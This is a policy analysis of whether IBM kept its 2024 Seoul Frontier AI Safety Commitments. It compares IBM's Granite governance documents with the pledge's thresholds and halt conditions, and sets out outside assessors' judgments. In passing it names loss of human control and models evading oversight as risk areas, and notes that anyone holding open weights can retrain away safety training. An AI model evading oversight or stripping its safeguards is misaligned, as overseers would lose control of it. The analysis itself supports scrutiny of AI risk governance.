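# IBM and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

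## What IBM promised at Seoul

In May 2024 IBM and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), a voluntary pledge that the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a company policy on severe risks from its most capable AI models, before the next summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. IBM published a short account of its existing AI governance three days before the summit. Most outside assessors have not counted it as a safety framework.

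IBM is an American technology company that sells AI mainly to other organisations. *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), the account IBM published before the Paris summit, describes the company's customers as governments and businesses in areas such as financial services, telecommunications and healthcare. IBM's own language models are called Granite. The company releases their weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. The newest, Granite 4.2, have 3, 8 or 30 billion weights, according to the French news report *IBM lance Granite 4.2, les tout derniers grands modèles de langage*, and companies can host them on their own machines without paying a royalty.

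### The signatories and the deadline

The two governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the summit, which followed one at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the original sixteen companies. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The British government updated its list on 7 February 2025, the day of IBM's post, and MLex (2025) reported four additions: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. Nvidia mainly designs chips, so being on the list is not good evidence that a company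 builds frontier models.

Signatories were to publish "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which the governments then expected in early 2025, but the text gives no calendar date. The press release makes clear that every company was to publish a framework unless it had already done so. OpenAI, for example, had adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before.

The commitments are voluntary. Their full text, reproduced in the AI policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes no penalty for a company that breaks them and assigns no outside body to check compliance. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge in the government's press release but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. A reporter for Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* asked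 the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date.

There was already some reason to doubt that voluntary promises would hold. Four large developers had agreed at Bletchley to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but three had not yet given it access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. The Seoul commitments came with no inspector and no fines, so holding signatories to account depended mostly on what they published. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, though the public can do so only if companies publish specific enough information.

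### What the safety framework has to contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, defines a framework as a corporate policy that sets out a company's risk management practices and gives reasons why they keep risk at an acceptable level. The policy can have any name, so Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both count.

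The Seoul commitments have eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes. Paragraphs I to V cover managing risk, paragraph VI covers accountability inside the company, and paragraphs VII and VIII cover openness to outsiders.

Under paragraph I, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models before it deploys them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It should consider what a model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work. Where appropriate, it should also consider test results from independent evaluators and governments.

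Paragraph II is what separates a safety framework from a general statement of AI ethics. A company must set thresholds, which are levels of severe risk that it will treat as intolerable unless safeguards reduce them. It must then assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one. Several conditions govern how the company arrives at its thresholds:

- It should take input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate. For IBM that means the United States.
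- The thresholds should be consistent with relevant international agreements that the home government has joined.
- The company should explain how it decided on them.
- It should give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

A company can define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of use, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the threshold. Signatories say they *will* set thresholds and assess models against them, while the explanation and examples *should* accompany the thresholds. A framework with poor examples is therefore weak, but a document with no thresholds omits something the signatories promised.

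The text does not list severe risks. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping to build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks companies later published cover two to four risk areas, typically drawn from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

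Paragraph III requires a company to explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds, such as changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights. Such security does little once the weights are public, so a company that releases weights, as IBM does, has to determine before release whether the risk is within the thresholds.

Under Paragraph IV, a company sets out in advance the explicit procedures it will follow if a model reaches a threshold. It continues developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest promise in the document, but its weakness is that the company both chooses the threshold and decides whether its model has crossed it.

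### A threshold in practice

Meta's framework of February 2025 shows how one company filled in paragraphs II and IV. Stelling and colleagues reproduce one of its entries, "Cyber 1", in which Meta aims to prevent an attack, automated from start to finish, that breaks into a large corporate network even though the network has all its security updates and requires a second proof of identity at login. In Meta's scenario, an AI system carries out the whole operation, for instance to hold a company to ransom or steal its most valuable intellectual property, either for far less than such a service costs on the black market or in a short time. Meta also lists as a warning sign a model's ability to reliably solve complex hacking exercises at a professional level.

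Cyber 1 is not itself the threshold. The thresholds lie in how much a model would help somebody carry out the scenario, and Meta (2025) tied a decision to each level:

| Level | What the model would do | What Meta said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Give no significant help towards the scenario | Release the model |
| High | Give significant help, without making the scenario possible | Withhold release and reduce the risk to moderate |
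| Critical | Make the scenario possible in a way nothing else does, with no adequate safeguard | Stop development |

An outsider can read this and know roughly what Meta had ruled out. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for clarity about the outcomes it wants to prevent, the highest mark on that criterion. The weak point is measurement, because Meta conceded that the science of testing was not yet advanced enough to set firm numbers for how much help counts as "significant", and left the final call to its senior managers. This is in tension with the requirement that someone be able to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold.

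The terms can also change. In the second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Cyber 1 concerns attacks that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The response at the critical level has changed from stopping development to developing "with mitigations". Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta had evaluated its Muse Spark model under the updated framework. The Seoul commitments allow such revisions if the company announces them publicly and gives its reasons.

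### Accountability and openness

The remaining paragraphs are less demanding. Under paragraph V, companies contribute to emerging standards and keep investing in their ability to do all of the above. Under paragraph VI, they maintain internal governance by assigning roles and responsibilities and providing enough resources. Internal governance takes up one of the eight paragraphs, and its purpose is to make sure the company keeps to the first five.

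Paragraph VII commits signatories to public transparency about how they are carrying out paragraphs I to VI. A company may withhold information only if the increase in risk, or the disclosure of sensitive commercial information, would be out of proportion to the benefit for society. It should still share the fuller details with trusted actors such as its home government, as appropriate. Meta relied on this kind of reasoning when it described its attack scenarios but withheld the individual steps.

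The exceptions give a company wide discretion, since it alone weighs the benefit to society against its commercial interest. But they apply only to details of implementation. The duty to publish a safety framework comes from the opening paragraph of the commitments, which has no exception for secrecy. It's also hard to see how the mere existence of a threshold could be a trade secret when other companies have published theirs. Outsiders can't give a company credit for unpublished thresholds, because they can't tell whether those thresholds exist.

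Under Paragraph VIII, IBM promised to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its models and its framework. A company could meet this commitment by stating that it involves no one from outside.

### The best practices that signatories also affirmed

Besides the framework, signatories affirmed that they would implement eight "current best practices". These have no deadline of their own:

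- testing of frontier models by internal and external teams who try to provoke severe and novel threats (red-teaming);
- work towards sharing information;
- investment in cybersecurity and in protection against insiders, to guard unreleased model weights;
- incentives for outsiders to find and report flaws;
- tools that let users tell whether audio or images come from AI;
- public reports on what models can do, where they fall short and which uses are appropriate;
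- research on risks to society;
- development of AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges.

IBM had already promised nearly all of this. In September 2023 it was one of eight companies in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which lists the same eight practices in the same order. Some of the Seoul wording is looser. For example, companies committed in 2024 to "work toward" sharing information on AI risks, whereas in 2023 they had committed to sharing it.

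IBM's new commitment in Seoul was the framework, including its thresholds and its promise to stop if safeguards fail. Evidence that IBM tests its models, documents them well or funds research on bias is relevant to the eight practices. It can't substitute for the framework, because the signatories made the two promises separately and set a deadline for only one of them.

### A pledge about frontier models only

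Every reference to AI models or systems in the commitments concerns only frontier AI. The signatories define this as any general-purpose, highly capable model or system that handles many kinds of task and can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

The definition gives no figure for training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), no benchmark score and no list of models. Its threshold also changes over time, since a model that matches the best one year can be far behind the next. A company with no model at that level could argue that it has nothing to write a framework about. But in the press release, the governments expected a framework from each company by name. Meta used the same definition to set the scope of its framework and applied it to its "forthcoming" models, so a signatory can write the rules before it has a model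 they cover. How much the definition's limited scope helps IBM depends on what Granite can do.

### What IBM said when it signed

Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, gave the company's statement in the government's press release. She said that "effective regulation coupled with corporate accountability" would let businesses and society benefit from AI, and that IBM was proud to continue its international engagement and its commitment to safe and responsible development. She did not mention a safety framework, thresholds or severe risks, and she did not suggest that the commitments might not apply to IBM's models. The omission matters little, because Nick Clegg did not mention a framework or thresholds in his statement for Meta in the same release either, and Meta published both.

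Two days later, at a group interview in Seoul, Montgomery argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself, according to The Asia Business Daily's *IBM Vice President*. As an example, she said that the algorithms behind personal credit decisions and restaurant recommendations are not fundamentally different. She also argued for openness, saying that more people examining a model will find more of its weaknesses. IBM had announced that same week that it was releasing Granite models openly.

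This position is coherent, but it is in tension with the pledge IBM had just signed. Paragraph II lets a company consider the context of use when it defines a threshold. However, thresholds exist because some models may be too dangerous to release, or even to build, whatever their intended use. A developer that publishes a model's weights also has little control over how it is used.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are easily confused with the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which IBM and thirteen other companies joined at the same summit on 22 May 2024. The Asia Business Daily mentions the Business Pledge. Its text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), commits companies to "robust internal governance and risk management policies", along with support for small businesses, training and fair access to AI. It has no thresholds, no promise to halt a model and no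 requirement for a framework by the Paris summit. A summary of a company's AI governance would meet much of the Business Pledge. But IBM's February 2025 post refers to the summit's "commitments for AI Frontier Safety", so IBM was clearly responding to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

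## What IBM published before the Paris summit

In its post of 7 February 2025, IBM noted that it had signed the Seoul commitments and gave more details about how its existing AI governance "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". Although the post's title includes the word "framework", this is a weaker claim than having written the framework the commitments ask for.

The post draws on older documents, three of which IBM calls the cornerstones of its approach: its Principles for Trust and Transparency, its Pillars of Trustworthy AI (explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy) and its AI Ethics Governance Framework. A central AI Ethics Board oversees the work. IBM says the board's job is to review uses of AI to help keep them in line with company principles and changing regulation.

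The post also cites IBM's Integrated Governance Program. IBM's *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance* credits the programme with uniform data standards, more proactive risk management and help in complying with regulation. Montgomery (2024) called it a "continuous compliance approach" and said IBM had used it in creating Granite.

About half of the post is a list of ten projects and partnerships, including the AI Alliance (which IBM founded with Meta to promote open AI), a set of standards for documenting where data come from, and several methods for reducing bias. The post does not contain the words "severe" or "threshold". If IBM had a framework in February 2025, it would have to be in the Responsible Use Guide for Granite, the document the post describes at greatest length.

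### The guide's four steps

IBM's *Responsible Use Guide* dates from October 2024, five months after the Seoul summit, and does not mention the commitments. IBM wrote it for businesses that build on openly released models, so much of it is advice to users. The rest explains how IBM makes Granite, in four steps:

1. Data preparation. IBM records where each dataset came from and on what terms. Lawyers and governance staff review a dataset before it enters the training collection, and filters look for hateful or abusive text, pirated material and malware.
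2. Training and alignment. After a model has learned to continue text, IBM trains it on example requests and answers, some written to teach safe behaviour. It then uses reinforcement learning to bring the answers closer to what people prefer.
3. Evaluation and vulnerability screening. IBM runs quick tests while the model is still training and fuller ones later, including tests for harmfulness, robustness and privacy. IBM staff and an outside company also try to make the model misbehave.
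4. Continuous feedback. IBM collects and ranks reports from users, then uses them to improve the model.

This is a process for finding and fixing faults, and the third step covers part of paragraph I of the pledge. But the process is for building IBM's current models. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the frameworks that other companies have published describe tests and safeguards that developers intend to use as their models become more capable. IBM's guide has no such plan.

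### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

IBM sorts the harms it trains Granite to avoid into seven categories: malicious use, system risks, information hazards, discrimination, societal risks such as disinformation, harms to people talking with a chatbot, and undesirable requests involving images or other media. Malicious use includes illegal activities, violence and extremism. Help with a biological weapon would presumably count as malicious use, but the guide does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

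Weapons appear once, in an appendix of 39 risks. The entry reads "Dangerous use (e.g., creating plans to develop weapons or malware)" and has no further explanation. Seven of the other entries concern intellectual property. IBM also lists the risk of running harmful code generated by a model, and it filters malware out of training data, but it doesn't describe any major cyberattack that a model might enable.

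The guide does not cover loss of control, such as a model evading human oversight. The closest topic it covers is "value misalignment", which IBM names as a core safety issue alongside bias and over-reliance on AI. IBM describes alignment as encoding human values in a model and making it follow a customer's business rules.

The tests have a similar emphasis. IBM describes three collections of questions that it has released for testing language models:

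- AttaQ has 1,402 questions meant to provoke harmful answers about deception, discrimination, harmful information, substance abuse, sexual content, personal information and violence.
- ProvoQ has 2,705 provocative questions about stigmatised minorities in the United States.
- SocialStigmaQA has roughly 10,000 prompts, built around 93 stigmas, that test whether a model amplifies social bias.

The guide gives no Granite scores on any of them and no findings from the attempts to make the models misbehave. Its only table of figures about the models covers the electricity used and carbon emitted in training.

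IBM acknowledges that safeguards will sometimes fail, writing that "effective risk mitigation does not mean zero risk". It recommends several layers of protection, including Granite Guardian, a separate set of models that check requests and answers for harmful content. Because some risk always remains, the pledge calls for developers to set thresholds for how much would be too much, but IBM does not set any.

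### The documents against the pledge

The table compares the post and the guide with paragraphs I to VIII. "Partly met" means IBM describes relevant work but leaves out something the paragraph requires, usually how that work applies to severe risks.

| Paragraph | What the pledge asks | What the post and guide contain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Assess the risks of models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Tests during and after training, with internal and external red-teaming; no assessment of a severe risk | Partly met |
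| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them, give examples and check models against them | No threshold and no example of an intolerable situation | Absent |
| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds | Data filters, safety training, Granite Guardian and controlled access to models; no thresholds for these to serve | Partly met |
| IV | Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold, including not developing or deploying it | No process for halting development or withholding a model | Absent |
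| V | Keep improving risk assessment, thresholds and safeguards, and contribute to standards | Safety research, open test sets and work with outside bodies; nothing on improving thresholds | Partly met |
| VI | Keep to paragraphs I to V through internal governance, roles and resources | An ethics board, a governance programme and mixed teams of specialists; no one responsible for thresholds or a halt | Partly met |
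| VII | Be publicly transparent about how the company carries out I to VI | Detail on data, training and types of test; nothing on II or IV, and no statement that IBM is withholding it | Partly met |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders help assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it | Outside red-teaming and user feedback on models; no outside review of a framework | Partly met |

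Some of these entries are debatable. Paragraph VI calls for governance that makes the company keep to paragraphs I to V, and IBM's documents set no thresholds for the board to enforce. A generous reader could still mark paragraph VI as met, because IBM has a governance structure and describes it. The lack of thresholds could also lead a strict reader to mark paragraph III as absent.

Paragraphs II and IV are much less open to interpretation. IBM could have met them in a few pages without changing anything else about its governance. Neither document contains a threshold, even a provisional one, or a statement that IBM considered setting one and decided its models didn't need one.

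### The release threshold IBM disclosed later

IBM does have one kind of risk threshold. In December 2025, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published the *IBM Transparency Report*, which contains IBM's answers to 100 questions about its models. Asked about risk thresholds, IBM replied that a model must average at least 0.8 across the seven AttaQ categories, where a higher score is safer. If a model scored lower, IBM would hold back its release until it had improved the model's safety.

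This threshold is good in form, and in one respect better than Meta's. It is numerical, the test questions are public, and IBM says what happens if a model fails. IBM reported that the Granite 3.0 model with 8 billion weights averaged about 0.85 and scored lowest, 0.81, on leaking personal information.

It does not satisfy paragraph II, though. The AttaQ categories are mostly everyday harms. A question about weapons could fall under "harmful information" or "violence", but the average would hide a bad result. If the top score is 1, a model could score 0 in one category and 1 in the other six, and still pass with an average of 0.86. AttaQ also measures whether a model gives harmful answers, which is weak evidence of how much a determined attacker could get out of it.

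Stanford CRFM had supplied a sample answer to the same question, in which a fictional developer would delay a model that could create biological weapons by itself. IBM's list of the risks it considers when developing Granite does not include biological weapons or cyberattacks. IBM's answers also came out ten months after the Paris summit, in another organization's questionnaire, so they do not change the table.

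### IBM's case for governing uses

IBM's February post argues that AI "performs according to how it is developed, trained, tuned, and used", so governance has to cover a system's whole life and deal with "a wide spectrum of risks". For example, the U.S. Open tennis tournament uses Granite for match commentary, but a bank could use the same model to sort loan applications, where a biased or invented answer might do serious damage. Testing the model alone would miss most of the difference between these two uses. A rule about biological weapons would also not address the failures IBM's customers are most likely to meet, such as leaked personal data.

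The pledge allows for this view, since a threshold can be based on the context of use, and IBM already restricted some uses. It told Stanford CRFM that the terms of watsonx, its commercial AI platform, forbid customers to use models for mass surveillance, generating malware, or fully automated decisions that put lives at risk. IBM could have built a framework around uses like these, stating which ones it considers intolerable and what it would do if its safeguards against them failed.

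However, the watsonx terms do not apply to people who download Granite from public sites under its open licence, and IBM told Stanford that it places no restrictions on how those models behave. IBM also has no data on how outside customers use Granite, even through watsonx. This is a large gap for severe risks, because the main concern is people who ignore the terms.

The argument from breadth is similarly limited, because the document IBM promised at Seoul was to be "focused on severe risks". IBM is right that bias and privacy deserve attention, and those harms are easier to document than an AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon, but a company can govern both kinds of risk.

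### What open weights do to a promise to withhold

In the February post, IBM also repeats Montgomery's argument from Seoul that openness helps people find a model's flaws. The argument has some merit even for severe risks. IBM told Stanford that it does not coordinate with any government or AI safety institute on testing finished Granite models, but a government institute can download one and test it for dangerous abilities without IBM's permission.

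IBM also pays two security companies, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to test selected Granite models before release and report their findings to IBM. It has since worked with HackerOne, which organises rewards for finding software flaws, on a programme worth up to $100,000 in its first year. IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne* reports that attempts to get round the safeguards succeed 0.03% of the time when Granite runs with Granite Guardian. That figure comes from HarmBench, a test that includes requests about chemical and biological weapons, so IBM has done some testing relevant to severe risks.

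But the figure holds only while Guardian is running, and anyone who downloads Granite can leave Guardian out. They can also retrain the model. IBM told Stanford CRFM that it addresses safety risks by training on example answers, and anyone with the weights can use the same technique to undo that training. IBM also releases the base versions of its Granite code models, which have not had this training. It does not measure its models' risks before this training, because its tests are meant for models that follow instructions.

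When IBM fixes a flaw in a service it runs, every user gets the fix, but it fixes an open model by publishing a new version, and anyone can keep using the flawed one. IBM has a policy for critical misuse of its open models, such as foreign-backed cyber operations, and aims to respond within 48 hours. In that time it can warn people and release a safer version, but it can't recall copies already downloaded.

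IBM gives Granite's weights to its launch partners about a week before the public launch, so its last chance to withhold a dangerous model comes before that handover. IBM's AI Ethics Board reviews Granite models before release and gives feedback. In its answers to Stanford, IBM does not say whether the board can stop a release, or what finding would lead it to do so.

Openness thus makes a threshold more important, and it doesn't prevent a company from writing one. Meta, which founded the AI Alliance with IBM, published its thresholds in the same month as IBM's post.

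### Later publications

As of early December 2026, IBM does not appear to have published a framework for severe risks, a revision of the February post or a progress report on the Seoul commitments. It has not disowned the pledge, and in its answers to Stanford it listed the Seoul commitments among five comprehensive voluntary AI commitments it had joined.

The closest thing to a successor is an undated web page about IBM's "Responsible Technology and Governance Framework". A Responsible Technology Board now sets standards for AI and other new technologies such as quantum computing. IBM's *What is responsible AI?* describes four components: principles, qualities that AI systems should have, effects on people and the environment, and governance practices. One principle is that technology should augment human capabilities. IBM also wants AI systems to cope with cyberattacks and unpredictable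 behaviour by other AI systems. The page doesn't mention Seoul, severe risks or thresholds.

IBM has also added to its safeguards for Granite. *Granite trust, safety and security*, an IBM page archived in November 2026, reports tests in which an automated attacker adapts over several turns of conversation, and digital signatures that let users check that a model comes from IBM. Granite's management system is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. These measures improve testing, security and internal governance, but the page contains no threshold for severe risk and no commitment to withhold a model.

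## How outside assessors judged IBM

The Seoul commitments put nobody in charge of checking compliance, so non-profits and university researchers have done so. Those who looked for a safety framework from IBM did not find one. IBM does better on broader measures. It scored about average on a similar set of promises to the White House and came first of 13 companies in a Stanford transparency ranking.

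### Whether the February post counts as a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, so it has some stake in companies adopting them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published the month after the Paris summit, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by then on nine elements, including capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. It mentions IBM only in a footnote, alongside Samsung, as an example of a company that had published "similar documents" in response to the commitments.

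That footnote is METR's most favourable comment on IBM's post, but it is weak evidence of compliance because METR did not explain how the documents were similar and left both out of its analysis. METR was more specific in a later index of company policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, where it wrote that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks".

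The absence of thresholds can't fully explain why METR left IBM out. METR counted capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in eight, and conditions for halting development in seven. Cohere's framework had none of these and focused on risks to Cohere's business customers, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. IBM's documents have much the same emphasis, so it's fair to ask why METR listed Cohere's and not IBM's.

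The main difference between Cohere and IBM is probably that Cohere at least took a position on severe risks. Stelling and colleagues found that Cohere explicitly excluded nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, because it considered the research on those dangers too immature. Readers may disagree with that reasoning, but IBM's post contains no comparable decision.

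The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog for the technology industry, graded the original sixteen signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker on whether they had kept each part of the promise, so publishing a document was not enough. On 19 February 2025 The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component. The ten included Meta and xAI, which had both published something, and Mistral AI, which had not. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

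The Midas Project did not name IBM in that announcement, so IBM's F is an inference from matching numbers. METR's list of published frameworks leaves out six of the original sixteen signatories: IBM, Samsung, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Midas Project probably gave an F to every company without a framework and to no others, which would include IBM, but the announcement doesn't confirm this.

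### Why the counts of failures differ

Twenty companies had joined the commitments by February 2025, and twelve of them have published frameworks that assessors recognise. Stelling and colleagues scored those twelve frameworks and named six companies that had not published "despite their commitments": 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two companies, IBM and Samsung, are in neither group.

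By contrast, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, write that eight of the twenty signatories failed to honour their commitment. They cite METR's December 2025 edition of *Common Elements* and reach eight by subtracting the twelve companies that had published safety policies, so their figure includes IBM and Samsung.

The two papers differ in how they label a company that published something other than a framework. METR's index lists the same six companies as having no framework and describes IBM and Samsung separately underneath. Stelling and colleagues cite METR for their list of frameworks, so they probably adopted its grouping, although they do not explain the omission. Zhang and colleagues treat every company outside the twelve as having failed.

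A count of seven would also be defensible. METR describes Samsung's document as a safety framework for AI that runs on the user's device, and does not repeat the criticism it makes of IBM. IBM's position is the same under either count, because neither paper places it among the companies that published a framework. Both papers relied on METR's work, so their agreement is better treated as acceptance of METR's reading of IBM's post than as independent confirmation of it.

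British lawmakers scrutinised Google after it delayed the technical report and model card (a summary of a model's tests and limits) for Gemini 2.5, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). They questioned whether Google had broken public commitments to release those documents. The case has no direct bearing on IBM's compliance.

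### How little publication guarantees

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it measures them, what it does about them and who inside the company is responsible. One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

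The twelve companies scored poorly. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best provision from any of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 54%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it was willing to accept, which is close to what the Seoul commitments mean by a threshold.

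These percentages do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. The researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company yet meets, and they marked companies down for phrases such as "may consider" even where the commitments allow discretion. They also scored only the text of each framework, so a company's score can be higher or lower than its actual practices would merit.

xAI is a good example of the gap between publishing a framework and keeping to it. Its draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, a model whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. It had also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite its promise to share evaluation results. Even the company with the top score has since weakened its promise: in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its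 commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, as Zhang and colleagues report.

IBM's failure to publish a framework does not show that it manages severe risks worse than every company that did. But a company could join the twelve with a short and undemanding document, which makes it harder to excuse IBM for not writing one.

### IBM's record on its White House promises

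IBM's 2023 commitments to the White House cover nearly the same topics as the eight best practices it affirmed at Seoul. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided those commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored sixteen companies on them. It counted only evidence that companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, which excluded IBM's February post. Two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

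IBM earned 16 of 30 points, or 53.3%, which was also the average. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% and Apple lowest with 13.3%. The six companies above IBM all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, so IBM had the best score among the ten non-members. Its points were very unevenly spread:

| Commitment | IBM's points | Credited | Not credited |
|---|---|---|---|
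| Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | Nothing | Internal tests covering misuse and national security; detail about external tests; coverage of all the listed risks |
| Information sharing | 2 of 4 | Membership of the AI Alliance and of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium | A lasting channel to government; a closed forum for sensitive information about risks |
| Security of model weights | 0 of 3 | Nothing | Security practices for Granite's weights; detection of insider threats; limits on staff access |
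| Reports of flaws by outsiders | 0 of 2 | Nothing | Bounties or prizes for finding flaws; inclusion of AI in an existing bounty programme |
| Identifying AI-made audio and images | 4 of 4 | All four points by default | None |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | Capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses, societal risks, adversarial testing | Safety results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
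| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | Safety research; privacy research and tools | An empowered trust and safety team; protection of children |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | $30 million of technology and services for water management; AI training for two million people | A programme to help citizens understand AI |

IBM received the four default points because its flagship models did not produce audio or images, so it had nothing to label. That may seem generous, but many other companies benefited in the same way, and removing that commitment for everyone would leave IBM with 46% and the average company with about 47%. IBM does somewhat worse if the eight commitments count equally, scoring 44% against an average of 49%, because it received no points on three of them.

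The zero for red-teaming is harsh. Wang and colleagues knew that IBM ran internal and external tests, but gave no credit because they found no evidence that the internal ones covered the required risks and no account of how the external ones worked. They did give IBM a point for publishing red-teaming results in its technical report on Granite 3.0. IBM would have scored higher on red-teaming under a scheme with half marks.

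IBM's zero for securing model weights means that Wang and colleagues found no public statement that IBM protects Granite's weights during development, although IBM sells security services of this kind to its customers. Eleven companies received a zero by the paper's main account. The paper gives the average score as both 17% and 23%, apparently because it marks Palantir as 0% in one place and 100% in another. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep security arrangements private, and the commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights.

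IBM has disclosed more since the study's cut-off. It told Stanford CRFM that it keeps its models in an internal store that controls access and records who uses it, which is relevant to at least one of the three security points it missed. The bounty programme with HackerOne would probably earn another point for reports by outsiders. A new assessment could put IBM above 53.3%, though other companies have changed too.

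The missing points that matter most for the Seoul commitments concern severe risks. To earn the point for red-teaming coverage, a company had to test for help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons and cyberattacks, for the effects of giving a model tools, for a model's ability to copy itself, and for societal risks such as bias. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it. IBM also lost its one point on public reporting because its safety results did not cover weapons of mass destruction. Wang and colleagues, who looked at a wider set of IBM's documents, thus found gaps on the same subjects that its responsible use guide mostly leaves out.

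The White House commitments did not require a framework, but IBM cannot argue that they excluded its models simply because other companies had far stronger ones. The version IBM signed applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model at the time, so it could cover a new Granite model.

### First place for transparency

The most favorable assessment of IBM comes from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose about their main models. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest. The average was 41. No company has scored higher in any of the index's three editions, and the best score in 2024 was 85.

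IBM earned this result with unusually detailed answers. Stanford HAI reports that it was the only company to describe its training data well enough for outside researchers to replicate it, and the only one to give outsiders such as auditors access to the data. In its answers to Stanford CRFM, IBM named the auditor, Schellman, and listed the companies it licenses data from. It also gave the share of its training text in each of twelve languages.

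Only some of the 100 indicators concern risk. Those cover, for example, the risks a developer considers, the thresholds it has set, its outside testers and its response to misuse. IBM's release threshold for Granite comes from this part of the questionnaire. Much of the rest covers data, computing power, energy use, distribution and a model's effects once people use it.

A developer can earn points by disclosing that it does not do something. Five of IBM's first ten points came from disclosing that it uses no customer data to train Granite and acquired no new data written by people, so it had no notices, instructions or working conditions to describe. On the question about the pay and protection of data workers, Stanford CRFM will award the point to a developer that discloses it does not know. This is reasonable in a measure of transparency, because the public learns something from each answer.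 But a developer can also score highly with no policy on a severe risk, provided it is open about what it does have. IBM can describe every dataset behind Granite 3.0 without having made the decision the Seoul commitments require about what would make a future model too dangerous.

Selling to businesses probably helps IBM's score as well. The four companies in the index that sell only to other businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models. Corporate customers have practical reasons to ask where training data came from, particularly if they fear copyright claims, but less reason to ask what IBM would do with a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

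xAI, unlike IBM, is one of the twelve signatories that have published a safety framework, but it tied for last place in the transparency ranking with 14 points. Stanford HAI found that xAI disclosed nothing about its training data, its models' risks or its efforts to reduce them.

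## Whether the pledge covers IBM's models

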